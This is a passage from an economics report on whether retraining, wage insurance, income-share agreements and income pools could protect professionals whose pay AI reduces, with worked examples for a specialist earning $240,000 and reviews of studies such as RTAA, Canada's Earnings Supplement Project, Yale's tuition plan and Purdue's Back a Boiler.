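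To recover the cost of studying, the specialist would need a new job that pays nearly $139,000, about 16% more than the job they turned down. That salary would not make up for any of the original loss.

The table applies the gains from the studies to the specialist's last 13 working years. Assuming that the gains continue until retirement is generous.

| Evidence | Extra pay per year | Present value |
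|---|---|---|
| AI-exposed trainees, 2012–23 | $5,900 | $59,000 |
| AI-exposed trainees, 2022–24 | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| Ohio college enrollees, years 3–4 (6%) | $7,200 | $72,000 |
| Ohio college enrollees, year 10 (13%) | $15,600 | $156,000 |

All of these fall short of the $188,000 in net income that the specialist would give up by studying for two years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to retraining, because many trainees took shorter courses. It also assumes that the $120,000 job is available at once. A specialist who would otherwise be unemployed for a year would give up less income by going back to school.

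The $50,000 gain that Hyman found would cover about 3.5% of the loss. It equaled about 2.1 years of average pay for workers whose petitions failed. If the gain rose in proportion to pay, a professional earning $120,000 would gain about $256,000, or 18% of the loss, but there is no evidence that it would for professionals.

A short course is more likely to pay off for someone this well paid. Six months of study would cover its cost if it raised later pay by about 3.5%. If it raised pay by 6%, the specialist would gain about $35,000 after costs, or 2.4% of the loss.

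## Wage insurance in experiments and age-cutoff studies

The example specialist would have to turn down the $120,000 job to retrain, whereas wage insurance would top up the pay from that job for a limited time. The main study of Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance (RTAA), TAA's wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over, found that the program raised earnings and paid for itself, but experiments in Canada and Germany found much smaller benefits.

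### How the payment changes a job search

A worker whose old wage was W and whose new wage is w receives a fraction s of the difference. While the payments last, the worker's income is:

income = w + s(W − w) = (1 − s)w + sW

With s = 0.5, the specialist would have $180,000 a year in the $120,000 job.

Suppose the specialist will keep looking unless a job brings in at least R a year. Without insurance, the job itself has to pay R. With insurance, it can pay less:

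lowest acceptable wage = (R − sW) ÷ (1 − s)

If R is $150,000, this comes to ($150,000 − $120,000) ÷ 0.5, or $60,000. The specialist would now accept a $100,000 offer that they would otherwise have rejected, so the search should end sooner. The payment also makes looking for work more worthwhile, because it raises the value of every offer below the old wage.

The drawback is that the specialist has less reason to hold out for a better-paid job. Each extra dollar of salary reduces the insurance payment by 50 cents, so the specialist's income rises by only 50 cents.

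But the $60,000 figure exaggerates the effect. R would probably rise, because someone who turns down one offer can expect the insurance to top up later ones too. If R rose to $170,000, the lowest acceptable wage would be $100,000. The payments are also temporary. If they lasted two years and the specialist planned to stay in the job for 15, then at a 3% discount rate the lowest acceptable wage would fall only from $150,000 to about $142,000. It would fall further for someone who planned to take a poor job first and move to a better one later.

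Wage insurance does not necessarily lower pay, even if people become less choosy. Employers tend to make worse offers to people who have been out of work for a long time, so someone who starts looking seriously in the first month may get a better job than someone who waits a year.

### How RTAA worked

Wage insurance began as a response to foreign trade. The economist Robert Lawrence and colleagues proposed it in 1984, and Lawrence and Robert Litan called it "earnings insurance" in a 1986 book on how to preserve free trade. Later supporters hoped it would help people leave declining industries for growing ones, where they could learn on the job while the insurance supplemented their pay. The US government began a small pilot in 2002 and replaced it with Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance (RTAA) in 2009.

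RTAA paid half the gap between the old and new wages for up to two years. From 2009 to 2011 it capped total payments at $12,000 and excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $55,000 a year. After 2011 these limits fell to $10,000 and $50,000.

A worker who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one would receive $5,000 a year and reach the $10,000 cap after two years. The two-year period began when the worker found a job or when ordinary unemployment benefits ran out (usually after 26 weeks), whichever came first. Someone who took a year to find work could therefore collect for only 18 months.

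State agencies calculated the payments from workers' pay stubs and sent them directly to the workers, so employers generally did not know who received them. People who became self-employed after their layoff could also collect. More than 30,000 workers received an average of about $5,600 each between 2009 and 2021.

### Workers just over and just under 50

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares workers on either side of the age cutoff for wage insurance. A worker laid off at 50 and a colleague laid off at 48 are likely to have similar prospects, but only the older one could claim the insurance immediately. If employment is noticeably higher just above the cutoff, the insurance is a likely cause. Comparing people who collected the insurance with people who did not would be misleading, because only those whose pay had fallen could collect.

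Something else changes at 50, though. Social Security's disability rules become more lenient, which leads some people to stop working. To remove this effect, Hyman and colleagues looked at workers whose petitions for TAA had failed. These workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance at any age. The calculation is:

effect of wage insurance = (jump at age 50 among approved workers) − (jump at age 50 among rejected workers)

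Two years after the layoff, approved workers just over 50 were 8.8 percentage points more likely to have a job than those just under 50. Among rejected workers, those just over 50 were 7.7 points less likely to have one. The difference between the two gaps is 16.5 points.

The study covered 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms in 24 states and Washington, DC. Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect faded to zero by the end of the fourth year. The table shows other results, with an asterisk marking effects small enough to be due to chance.

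| Outcome | Effect of eligibility | Approved workers just under 50 |
|---|---|---|
| First period without work | −1.0 quarters | 5.9 quarters |
| Total time without work over four years | −1.3 quarters | 7.2 quarters |
| Found any job within four years | +0.8 points* | 80% |
| Pay in first full quarter of new job | +$338* | $7,929 |
| Changed industry within four years | −3.7 points* | 69% |
| Total earnings over four years | +$18,260 | $68,630 |

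The 27% earnings gain does not include the insurance payments. About two thirds of it came from working more. The rest came from higher pay among people with jobs, mostly in the fourth year. Eligible workers did not take noticeably worse jobs, as measured by starting pay, the size and age of the employer, or how long they stayed. Contrary to early supporters' hopes, wage insurance did not move people into new industries, although most of these workers changed industry anyway.

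### How large was the effect?

Much of the estimated gain depends on the earnings of rejected workers. A chart in NBER's summary of the study, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), shows that approved workers just over 50 earned roughly $10,000 more over four years than those just under 50. The estimate rises to $18,260 because rejected workers just over 50 earned much less than those just under 50. If something other than the disability rules lowered the older rejected workers' earnings, the true gain could be closer to $10,000.

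Hyman and colleagues test the adjustment for disability rules at age 55, when those rules loosen again but wage insurance doesn't change. Among approved workers, those just over 55 did worse than those just under 55, and the drop was about as large as the one among rejected workers at 50. This makes the adjustment much more credible.

The program's large effect is still surprising, given how few people collected. In estimating administrative costs, Hyman and colleagues assume that about half of eligible workers used any TAA service and that at most a quarter of the 50-year-olds who did so received wage insurance. That would be at most about 12.5% of eligible workers, which is close to the gain in employment. The main analysis covers firms where they expected more people to collect, so the share there was probably higher.

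People who never collected wage insurance may have responded to it too. An eligible worker might search harder because of the insurance and then find a job that pays too much to qualify. Among workers under 50 who found new jobs, 32% earned more than before or more than the program's limit. But the larger estimates would be right only if many people responded this way.

When Hyman and colleagues simulated the program with a standard model of job search, wage insurance shortened the first period without work by about six weeks, compared with their estimate of three months. The two results are statistically compatible, because the estimate's margin of error runs from about three weeks to a little over five months.

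Some of the employment gap between older and younger workers may also have arisen because the younger ones were in class. They could get TAA's retraining and extended income support but not wage insurance. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found that most of the younger workers in a Virginia sample used the retraining, while many older ones went straight back to work.

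The Virginia study followed 2,030 displaced workers. Of those laid off at 50 to 54, 30% received wage insurance, compared with 5% of those laid off at 45 to 49. The older group was more likely to be working during the first three years, but after that its earnings relative to previous pay were equal to the younger group's or slightly lower. This comparison probably understates the benefit of wage insurance, because older workers usually recover less well from a layoff, but it gives little reason to expect a lasting gain.

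### Did the program pay for itself?

Hyman and colleagues calculate that faster returns to work saved the government $10,818 per eligible worker. Slightly more than half of the savings came from lower unemployment benefits and the rest from taxes on higher earnings. They estimate that the program cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, including $149 for administration. The true cost was probably lower, because they assume that everyone who had heard of the program collected an average payment.

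The program's gains still exceed its costs if one counts only the approved workers, whose gain was smaller. However, the savings on benefits might not carry over to a program outside TAA. Workers in TAA could receive income support for more than two years, so the government saved money when somebody found a job after five quarters instead of six. Ordinary unemployment benefits usually stop after two quarters, so the same improvement would save nothing.

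Without those savings, taxes would have to cover the cost. At the study's tax rates, about 27% including payroll tax, an $18,260 gain would bring in about $4,900. A $10,000 gain would bring in about $2,700, slightly less than the estimated cost. So wage insurance for modestly paid workers might not fully pay for itself, but its net cost would probably be small.

### The Canadian and German experiments

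Canada tested wage insurance in the mid-1990s by offering it to randomly chosen people. The Earnings Supplement Project enrolled 8,144 people in five cities (Voyer, 2010, *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project*). Half of them could receive 75% of the gap between their old and new earnings, up to C$250 a week. Voyer headed the organization that ran the trial.

To qualify, workers had to find a full-time job with a different employer or at a different site within 26 weeks of the offer. Payments stopped two years after the offer, so anyone who took longer to find work had less time to collect them.

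The offer raised the share of people who found full-time work within the 26 weeks by 4.4 percentage points. But fifteen months after enrollment, people who had received it were earning 4.6% less on average than those who had not. Voyer suggests that the supplement may have led a few people to accept lower-paid jobs than they would have otherwise. It had almost no effect on how long people drew unemployment benefits.

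The trial therefore did not pay for itself. Over 15 months, it cost the government C$1,340 for each person offered the supplement, before counting the extra income tax. Those people ended up only C$569 better off on average, because they earned less from work.

The two in ten who received payments, however, collected a substantial amount, C$8,705 on average, and 44% were still collecting when the two years ended. In focus groups, participants said the offer had not made them search harder or start earlier, but had led them to consider entry-level jobs. Voyer concludes that governments should not expect wage insurance to speed up the return to work by much, but that it can compensate people who bear an unusually large share of the cost of economic change.

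Germany's Entgeltsicherung program covered half of the wage gap for displaced workers aged 50 and over in the first year and 30% in the second. For *Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers* (2016), Stephan, van den Berg and Homrighausen mailed brochures about the program to randomly chosen unemployed men. The brochures raised awareness by 20 percentage points and led more men to use the program, but the researchers found no positive effects for men aged 50 to 54.

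This is weak evidence against wage insurance, because only one man in five learned about the program from the brochures. If brochure recipients were 1 percentage point more likely to find work, the estimated effect of knowing about the program would be 1 ÷ 0.20, or 5 points. Dividing by 0.20 multiplies any chance difference between the groups by five as well. Earlier German studies also found minimal effects, and reported that workers had to apply before starting a new job and that job centers showed little interest in programs for older people.

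### Why the results differ

The Canadian trial was large enough to detect a gain in job-finding of 8 to 17 percentage points. With about 4,000 people in each group, chance alone would rarely change the difference between groups by more than about 2 points. Sample size is therefore not a convincing explanation for why the trial found little, though Hyman and colleagues suggest it was part of the reason, along with how few people collected.

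Low take-up does not clearly explain the difference either. In Canada, 20% of people who received the offer collected payments. The Virginia figure for older workers was 30%, but it excluded people who had used no government employment services, so the share of all eligible Americans who collected may have been lower than in Canada.

The deadline probably had more effect. Six in ten Canadians offered the supplement did not find a job in time, and more than 40% of eligible Americans who found work took longer than 26 weeks. The American pilot had the same deadline before 2009 and made few payments, although many workers also had not heard of it.

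Still, the deadline cannot explain the whole difference. The American effect on job-finding was particularly strong after only one quarter without work, when a 26-week deadline would not yet have excluded anyone. People should also look for work faster when they face a deadline, but Canadian job-finding rose only slightly.

The programs also gave workers different incentives. A Canadian with a 75% subsidy kept 25 cents of each extra dollar of salary, as long as the weekly cap did not apply, compared with 50 cents in the United States. This could help explain why earnings fell in Canada but not in the United States. The comparison groups differed too. The Canadian group had ordinary unemployment insurance, whereas the American group could retrain while receiving extended income support. An incentive to take a job will look more effective when people in the comparison group can take a long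 course instead.

Another Canadian experiment had results more like RTAA's. The Self-Sufficiency Project offered welfare recipients half the difference between their earnings and a fixed benchmark if they found full-time work within a year. According to Hyman and colleagues, it raised employment and earnings and paid for itself. A version called SSP Plus also provided intensive help with employment for up to three years. Oreopoulos, Riddell and Ryan (2025) found that this help raised participants' annual earnings by 20% to 27% over 20 years.

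Long-term welfare recipients are very different from displaced professionals, but the result supports Voyer's suggestion that governments combine wage insurance with help finding a job. Many specialists have not applied for a job in decades. If that help led the example specialist to a job paying $130,000 instead of $120,000, the extra pay would be worth $119,000 over 15 years.

Canada's trial has the cleaner comparison because people were chosen at random to receive the offer. RTAA is closer to what a 52-year-old American would encounter, and its records cover four years. Together, the studies suggest that wage insurance helps some people return to work sooner, but probably by less than the main American estimates imply.

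### Would it work for professionals?

The approved workers in the American study had earned about $45,000 a year before their layoffs, and only 17% had a college degree. Hyman and colleagues found that the program's effects did not differ significantly by education. But hardly any of these workers can have been in the example specialist's position, and a payment that persuades someone to take a $30,000 job may matter little to someone considering a $120,000 job.

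The study also measures the effect only around age 50. A 35-year-old surgeon has more time to benefit from learning another specialty, so wage insurance might encourage younger specialists to change fields even though it did not do so for older workers. It could also encourage them to leave medicine sooner than they should. Evidence from RTAA cannot settle this because workers under 50 were not eligible.

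RTAA was also small, with fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims eligible, so employers had little reason to change the wages they offered. The New York Fed's *Wage Insurance* (2024), by the same researchers, warns that a larger program might lead employers to lower wage offers.

Suppose a firm that would have paid the specialist $120,000 knows that the government will cover half of any drop in the specialist's pay. It could offer $100,000 instead, saving $20,000 a year. The specialist's income would fall by only $10,000, from $180,000 to $170,000, and taxpayers would pay the other $10,000. Competition for the specialist might prevent this. But if AI lowered demand for a whole profession, firms would compete less for workers, and many more applicants would have insurance.

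A large program might also help insured workers partly at the expense of others. If a hospital has one vacancy, an insured applicant who accepts it a month earlier may take it from somebody else. In a study of a small program, this hardly affects the comparison group, so the estimate would include the insured worker's gain but omit most of the other person's loss.

Temporary payments make most sense if pay recovers after a few years. The American study followed workers for only four years, and by then the approved and rejected workers aged 47 to 53 were earning, on average, slightly more than half of what they had earned before. This average includes the roughly 40% who had no job, counted as earning nothing. The study therefore can't show what happens to someone who keeps working until retirement in an occupation that pays half as much.

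### What the specialist would receive

The example specialist would get nothing from RTAA because the new job pays more than $50,000. To qualify, the specialist would have to take a job paying at least $70,000 a year less than the one on offer. The payments would then reach the $10,000 cap in less than six weeks.

If Congress removed the earnings limit but kept the cap, the specialist could take the $120,000 job and receive payments at a rate of $60,000 a year. These would reach the cap after two months and cover 0.7% of the $1.43 million loss. Even a specialist whose new job paid $230,000 would reach the cap, receiving $5,000 a year for two years, the same total as one whose pay had halved.

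Other plans have had similar limits. President Obama's 2016 proposal for a broader program would have paid at most $10,000 over two years to people whose new jobs paid less than $50,000, according to Wandner's *Wage Insurance as a Policy Option in the United States* (2016). Canada's trial ignored any previous earnings above the maximum that unemployment insurance covered, which was far below $120,000, so the specialist would have had no loss under its formula.

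Without either limit, RTAA would pay the specialist $60,000 a year for two years, worth about $115,000 at a 3% discount rate. This is much more than it would pay with the limits, but it covers only 8% of the loss, because the payments stop after two years and the loss continues for another 13.

Robert LaLonde, a co-author of the 1993 study of displaced workers, made the case for longer cover in a 2007 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. For a wage loss that lasts until retirement, the share that wage insurance covers is:

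share covered = s × (value of $1 a year while payments last) ÷ (value of $1 a year until retirement)

The table applies this formula to the specialist, with s = 0.5 in every row.

| Program rules | Present value of payments | Share of the $1.43 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| RTAA as it operated | $0 | 0% |
| RTAA without the earnings limit | $10,000 | 0.7% |
| No earnings limit or cap, 2 years | $115,000 | 8% |
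| No earnings limit or cap, 5 years | $275,000 | 19% |
| No earnings limit or cap, 10 years | $512,000 | 36% |
| No earnings limit or cap, until age 67 | $716,000 | 50% |

Longer cover also weakens the incentive to find better-paid work. A job that paid $10,000 more until retirement would normally be worth $119,000 to the specialist. Two years of uncapped insurance would reduce this gain by about $9,600, or 8%, because higher pay would mean smaller insurance payments. Insurance until age 67 would cut the gain in half. As long as the new job pays less than the old one, insurance reduces the gain from higher pay by the same percentage as it reduces the original loss.

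The moral hazard in a two-year program is therefore fairly small for someone who expects to keep the new job until retirement. Longer cover is not necessarily a bad idea, since even with insurance until 67, the specialist would keep $5,000 a year from a $10,000 raise. But the studies cannot show how people would behave under longer cover, because nobody in them could collect for more than two years.

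Even the most generous row in the table applies only to specialists who have lost a job, so the consultant whose fees have fallen from $200 to $100 an hour would get nothing. If the program paid for any fall in income, the consultant could qualify, but so could someone who had chosen to work half as many hours. RTAA partly avoided this problem for employees by comparing hourly wages instead of total earnings. With a 50% subsidy, the same method would pay the consultant $50 for every hour worked, but consultants set their own fees and could agree to a low one in return for a favor from the client.

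## Income-share agreements and income pools

An income-share agreement (ISA) provides money or training in return for a percentage of later income. It would help the consultant whose fees have halved, because the payments fall with income, whatever the cause. The provider bears part of the loss.

### How much of a loss the contract covers

Besides the percentage and the term, most contracts have an income floor, below which the holder pays nothing, and a cap on total payments. *Income Share Agreements*, a study by Zaber, Steiner and colleagues for the research organization RAND, gives the example of a contract that takes 8% of income for 48 months, with a floor of $30,000. Someone earning $25,000 a year pays nothing, and someone earning $40,000 pays $3,200 a year. Months without any income count toward the 48, so a layoff reduces the total owed rather than just postponing it.

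Between the floor and the cap, the insurance is simple:

fall in payment = percentage owed × fall in income

If the example specialist owes 5% of income, the payment drops from $12,000 a year to $6,000 when pay halves, so the contract covers $6,000 of the $120,000 annual loss. If the contract lasted until age 67, it would cover about $72,000 in present value, or 5% of the $1.43 million loss. It would cover half the loss only if the specialist owed half of their income.

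Actual contracts cover less. They often take 2% to 10% of income for two to ten years, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *The Consumer Finance Podcast x Payments Pros* (2026), a discussion among lawyers who advise the industry. A contract signed at 25 would end well before 52. Some contracts also exclude income above a maximum. With a $120,000 maximum, the specialist would owe $6,000 a year both before and after the loss.

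The cap on total payments has a similar effect. It is usually a multiple of the sum advanced, such as 1.2, 1.5 or 2.5. With an advance of $20,000 and a multiple of 1.5, the specialist pays at most $30,000. If the specialist's pay halves and payments fall from $12,000 to $6,000 a year, reaching the cap takes five years instead of two and a half, but the total is the same unless the term ends first.

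### Signing before training or in mid-career

When a student signs an ISA before training, neither side knows what the skill will be worth in 20 years. If AI halves pay in the field while the contract is still running, the investor loses half of the remaining payments. A student with an ordinary loan would still owe the same amount.

Investors could also charge more in fields they expect to decline. American lenders have some data for this. In *Can Private Markets Fill the Gap?*, Turner (2026) found that graduates of law and business programs where students borrow more also earn much more, whereas in social work and physical therapy they earn only slightly more. But lenders can learn little from past earnings about how a new technology will affect pay, and Turner notes legal barriers to using program-level data in lending decisions.

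A 52-year-old specialist who sells a share of future income faces a different problem, because the price depends on how likely a fall in pay looks on the day of signing. Suppose an investor wants a 3% return and buys 5% of the specialist's income until age 67. The share is worth $143,000 if pay is sure to stay at $240,000 a year, but only $72,000 if pay is about to halve.

| Chance that pay will halve | Price of the 5% share | Specialist's gain if pay does halve | Share of the $1.43 million loss |
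|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $143,000 | $71,000 | 5% |
| 10% | $136,000 | $64,000 | 4.5% |
| 50% | $107,000 | $36,000 | 2.5% |
| 100% | $72,000 | $0 | 0% |

Once everyone can see the decline, the specialist can still raise cash but can no longer pass on the loss. The table also applies only if the investor knows as much as the specialist. An investor who suspects that the specialist knows more will offer less.

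### Friedman's proposal and Yale's experiment

The economist Milton Friedman proposed contracts of this kind in a 1955 essay on the role of government in education. Investors would finance a student's training in return for a share of later earnings, and gains on successful students would offset losses on the others. Friedman conceded that buying part of someone's earning capacity was economically equivalent to partial slavery, but saw no legal obstacle to it. He also outlined a government version, in which graduates would pay a percentage of any earnings above the usual wage for people without the training, and the government would collect it along with income tax.

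Yale tried something similar in 1971 with its Tuition Postponement Option, which James Tobin, another Nobel-winning economist, helped design. The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Plan Opens Option* (1971) reported that 1,350 students, nearly a quarter of the university, were borrowing a total of $1 million through the plan in its first semester.

Borrowers promised to pay 0.4% of their annual income for every $1,000 they borrowed. (The Yale Daily News gives the rate as 4%, apparently a slip, since someone who borrowed $5,000 would then have owed a fifth of their income.) Unusually, each class shared its debt, so everyone kept paying until the whole group had repaid what it owed or 35 years had passed.

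Yale therefore left most of the risk with the borrowers. If one graduate earned little, classmates had to pay for longer. If a technology had cut the pay of the entire class, they would all have kept paying. No outside investor would have absorbed the loss until the 35 years ran out.

About 3,300 people joined Yale's Tuition Postponement Option before the university closed it to new borrowers in 1978. Defaults, inflation and changes in tax law kept the debt from shrinking as planned. Higher Education Strategy Associates' *The Yale Tuition Postponement Option* adds that Yale had trouble keeping in touch with graduates and getting them to disclose their incomes.

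Borrowers could also leave the plan by paying 150% of the original loan plus interest, and wealthier participants did. Someone who had borrowed $5,000 owed 2% of income, or $2,000 a year on a salary of $100,000. Leaving interest aside, the $7,500 buyout cost less than four years of payments. Those who stayed had lower incomes and more debt per person. After years of complaints and threats of lawsuits, Yale changed the terms in 1999 and ended collections in 2001.

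Even so, the 35-year limit made this one of the few contracts that could have covered a specialist in their fifties, since someone who graduated at 22 might still have been paying at 57. For the example specialist, payments on a 2% share would have fallen by $2,400 a year for five years, offsetting about $11,000, or 0.8%, of the loss.

### Purdue's fund

Purdue University in Indiana revived the idea in April 2016 with Back a Boiler, a program named after its sports teams' nickname. It offered third- and fourth-year students an alternative to private loans and to federal loans for parents, according to Purdue's *Purdue launches innovative college funding model* (2016). This time investors carried the risk. Graduates paid a percentage of their income for ten years, starting six months after they left, and the program's second fund had 11 investors, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Millions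 Raised For ‘Back a Boiler’*. Purdue eventually counted more than 1,200 contracts worth $13.9 million, or about $11,600 each.

Purdue stopped offering new contracts in June 2022. The official reason was that Vemo Education, the company that had administered them, was gone, and its replacement would collect payments on existing contracts but not help issue new ones (Tamez-Robledo, 2022, *Purdue University Suspends Income-Share Agreements, Its Loan Alternative*).

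In March 2022 the US Department of Education announced that it regarded ISAs for college as private education loans, so colleges had to follow the rules for such loans. That month the Student Borrower Protection Center (2022), an advocacy group, accused Purdue of unlawful conduct and demanded refunds for students. The Hechinger Report wrote that several other colleges stopped offering ISAs as lawsuits and government restrictions increased.

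Even with a willing foundation behind it, Purdue could not easily keep a program of this size going after a single supplier failed. This does not show that the contracts lost money, but a contract meant to protect someone for 30 years would need a sturdier organization to administer it.

### The coding school that promised to share the risk

ISAs became more popular at short vocational courses than at universities. Students on these courses often cannot get federal loans, and an ISA appears to give the school a financial stake in whether its graduates find work. Lambda School, founded in San Francisco in 2017, was the best-known example. It taught web development and data science in six to nine months and charged $20,000, according to a case summary from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

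The usual contract took 17% of income for two years once a graduate earned at least $50,000, up to a total of $30,000. This protects a graduate who never finds a programming job, but not one who has already done well. Anyone earning more than about $88,000 would reach the cap within the two years, so a fall in pay from $240,000 to $120,000 would not reduce the total they pay.

The school changed its name to BloomTech in 2022. In April 2024 the regulator found that the company and its chief executive, Austen Allred, had deceived students by telling them the contracts were not loans and carried no risk. CFPB (2024) put the average finance charge at about $4,000. BloomTech had advertised job-placement rates as high as 86%, while its internal figures were closer to 50% and sometimes as low as 30%. The company had also sold some contracts to investors, so it received money before the graduates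 found jobs. This weakened its incentive to help them find work, which was supposed to make the contracts attractive.

CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) required BloomTech to leave consumer lending permanently. It also required the company and Allred to pay more than $164,000 in penalties into a CFPB fund for victims.

The regulator acted because of the deception, but the low placement rates were a problem in themselves. If only half of students make payments, those who do must pay an average of $40,000 for the school to collect its price of $20,000 per student, but the cap was $30,000.

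### What students know about their future pay

Yale's graduates could leave when they knew they had done well. Students may also know something about their prospects before they sign. If three students expect to earn $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000 a year and each needs $20,000, an investor who can't tell them apart would have to charge each about 3.3% of income for ten years to break even, ignoring interest. The highest earner would pay almost $27,000 and might prefer a loan. Without that student, the rate rises to 4%, and the middle student would pay $24,000. If the middle student also declines, the last one must pay 5%, and the contract no longer spreads risk among students.

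Herbst and Hendren (2021), in *Opportunity Unraveled*, tested whether American students know enough for this to happen. They used a government survey that asked people starting college in 2011–12 what they expected to earn, then followed them until 2017. Anyone could guess that engineering students will earn more than drama students, so expectations matter only if they contain something that an investor could not find out. The basic test, described in Herbst and Hendren's *Online Appendix*, is a regression:

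ln(actual salary) = a + b × ln(expected salary) + effects of academic record and college

If *b* is above zero, students who expect to earn more do earn more than others with the same observable characteristics. Herbst and Hendren found that students had this private knowledge about their future earnings, and also about whether they would stay in college, find work and repay their loans.

To turn this into a price, Herbst and Hendren calculated what an investor would collect if everyone with the same or worse prospects signed up. They found that a typical student would have to expect to repay $1.64 in present value for every dollar of funding. Equivalently, an investor who offered terms that were fair for the typical student would recover only about 61 cents per dollar (1 ÷ 1.64). They estimated that students would not accept a price that high, even allowing for the value of the insurance,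 so the market would collapse. Hendren reached a similar conclusion about job-loss insurance.

The estimate of what students would accept depends on how much they dislike risk, which is hard to measure. Purdue did find more than 1,200 students willing to sign income-share agreements, but this is weak evidence that a national market could work. The contracts were small, the students had already finished half of their degrees, and the alternative was a relatively expensive loan.

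Private knowledge could be a bigger or smaller problem with specialists than with students. A 52-year-old specialist knows much more than a first-year student about their own clients, health and willingness to keep working. But few people starting college in 2011 could have known which occupations AI would affect, so early contracts may suffer less from private knowledge about AI than from private knowledge about individual ability. Investors would still have to account for what students know about everything other than AI.

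### Loans that governments collect

Governments have had more success. Australia introduced loans with income-based repayment in 1989, and Britain followed in the late 1990s. English students who started courses after the summer of 2023 repay 9% of earnings above £25,000, and the government cancels whatever is left after 40 years. In Australia, repayments in 2025–26 started at 15 cents for each dollar of income above A$67,000.

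If an English graduate's pay falls from £100,000 to £50,000, the annual repayment falls from £6,750 to £2,250. The £4,500 difference is 9% of the loss, more than the 5% contract covers. However, a graduate who has been earning £100,000 would normally have cleared a £50,000 debt within about ten years, so by age 52 there would be no repayments left to reduce. If some debt remained, lower repayments would leave more to pay later, unless the 40-year term ended first.

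These loans therefore insure against a career that never pays well, but offer little protection to someone who loses a well-paid one. They show how a large scheme can avoid the problems at Yale. Employers or the tax office collect the money, so graduates can't stop paying by losing touch with the university. Taxpayers have to cover unpaid debts, although students can usually avoid the loans by paying tuition upfront. Successful graduates owe only their own balance with interest, not their classmates' debts, so they have less reason to stay out of the scheme.

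A scheme without taxpayer support would have to charge successful graduates more. *Higher education funding* (2024) models such a scheme, with voluntary income-contingent loans. Students who expect high pay borrow too little through it, because they would be subsidizing the others and they ignore how their joining would improve the terms for everyone. Letting students combine an income-contingent loan with an ordinary one reduces the problem, because promising students may be willing to borrow part of the money through the scheme even if they would not borrow all of it that way.

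### The American market in 2026

ISAs were never a large part of student finance. A spokesperson for the industry's now-defunct trade association estimated that students signed about $300 million of new contracts in 2020, compared with about $12 billion of private student loans. Zaber and colleagues knew of no reliable total for the market. In their survey, about 40% of American adults said they would consider an ISA. Half of the institutions offering ISAs did not publish enough information for students to estimate their payments.

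A federal law signed in July 2025 may increase demand for ISAs. It closed the Grad PLUS loan program to new borrowers and capped federal loans for most graduate students at $20,500 a year and $100,000 in total, with higher limits for degrees such as law and medicine. Lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke expect private loans and ISAs to fill some of the gap. *Rethinking Law School Financing*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describes a small nonprofit program that already uses ISAs to finance law students at Stanford.

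States are also regulating ISAs. In February 2025 Oregon notified ISA providers that they need a consumer finance license, according to the law firm Hudson Cook. An Illinois law specifically for ISAs requires providers to show what students would pay at different incomes, and ends the obligation if the student dies or becomes permanently disabled. It also limits the percentage of income, the number of payments and the length of the contract, and caps the effective interest rate at 8.5% or a market-linked rate.

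The interest cap protects students from bad deals, but it also limits how much insurance an investor can afford to provide. Suppose an investor advances each student $10,000 and needs a 5% return over ten years. Students must then pay an average of $1,295 a year. If the cap is equivalent to 8.5% interest, no student pays more than about $1,524 a year, so the investor earns the required return only if payments average at least 85% of the maximum. If AI halved the pay of everyone in the program and payments fell by half, the investor would take a large loss, and the cap would have kept it from earning enough in good years to offset that loss.

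### Pools of people in the same line of work

Workers can also share income with each other, without an investor. Yale's plan partly worked this way, since classmates who earned more helped repay the debts of those who earned less. Sports Illustrated's *Most Minor Leaguers Won't Reach MLB, So Why Not Share the Risk?* (2018) described pools that the startup Pando Pooling set up for minor-league baseball players. Most of these players earn little and never reach the major leagues, while the best eventually become rich. Pool members agree that those who succeed will share part of their pay with those who don't.

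Suppose ten specialists, each earning $240,000, contribute 10% of their income and split the pot equally. Each pays in $24,000 and gets $24,000 back. If one member's income halves, that member contributes $12,000 and receives $22,800, a net gain of $10,800. The other nine lose $1,200 each. In general:

net gain = contribution rate × (average income in the pool − member's own income)

The table shows how the protection shrinks as more members suffer the same loss. The present values assume the lower incomes last 15 years.

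| Members whose income halves | Net gain for each of them per year | Present value | Share of the $1.43 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,800 | $129,000 | 9% |
| 3 | $8,400 | $100,000 | 7% |
| 5 | $6,000 | $72,000 | 5% |
| 10 | $0 | $0 | 0% |

Income pools suit baseball players because the number of well-paid jobs in the sport hardly changes. The 30 major-league teams each have 26 places on their active rosters for most of the season, so when one pitcher misses out, somebody else gets the place. A large enough group of prospects can be fairly sure that some of its members will do well. Ten medical translators who pooled their incomes would not have that assurance, because AI could cut all their fees at once.

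A higher contribution rate would protect each member better. At 50%, if only one member's pay halved, that member would gain $54,000 a year, or 45% of the loss. But each member would then keep only 55 cents of every extra dollar, compared with 91 cents at a 10% rate. Someone who found the work tiring could work less at the others' expense.

### Mixing professions

A pool of surgeons, translators, electricians and patent attorneys might survive a shock that ruined one of its members' occupations. Equal contributions from people with very different salaries would mostly transfer money from surgeons to translators, though, so the surgeons would not join. The pool would need to measure each person against their own earlier pay:

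net gain = contribution rate × old income × (average fraction of old pay that members still earn − fraction that this member still earns)

The average has to give more weight to people with higher old incomes, or the payments will not balance. Suppose ten people from ten professions each earned $240,000 and contribute 10% of their income. If AI halves pay in two of the professions, members still earn 90% of their old pay on average, and each of the two whose pay fell receives a net $9,600 a year, or 8% of the loss. If AI halves pay in eight professions, the average falls to 60%, and each person whose pay fell receives a net $2,400, or 2% of the loss.

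The pool would therefore need professions that AI affects differently, and different job titles do not guarantee that. Lawyers, accountants and consultants all spend much of their time analyzing documents, and one good system could reduce the value of that work in all three fields. A better mix would include people whose pay might rise when AI gets cheaper, such as electricians who wire data centers. These members would also be the first to want to leave. If one member's income in the original pool of ten doubled to $480,000 while the others' stayed the same, that member would owe the rest a net $21,600 a year.

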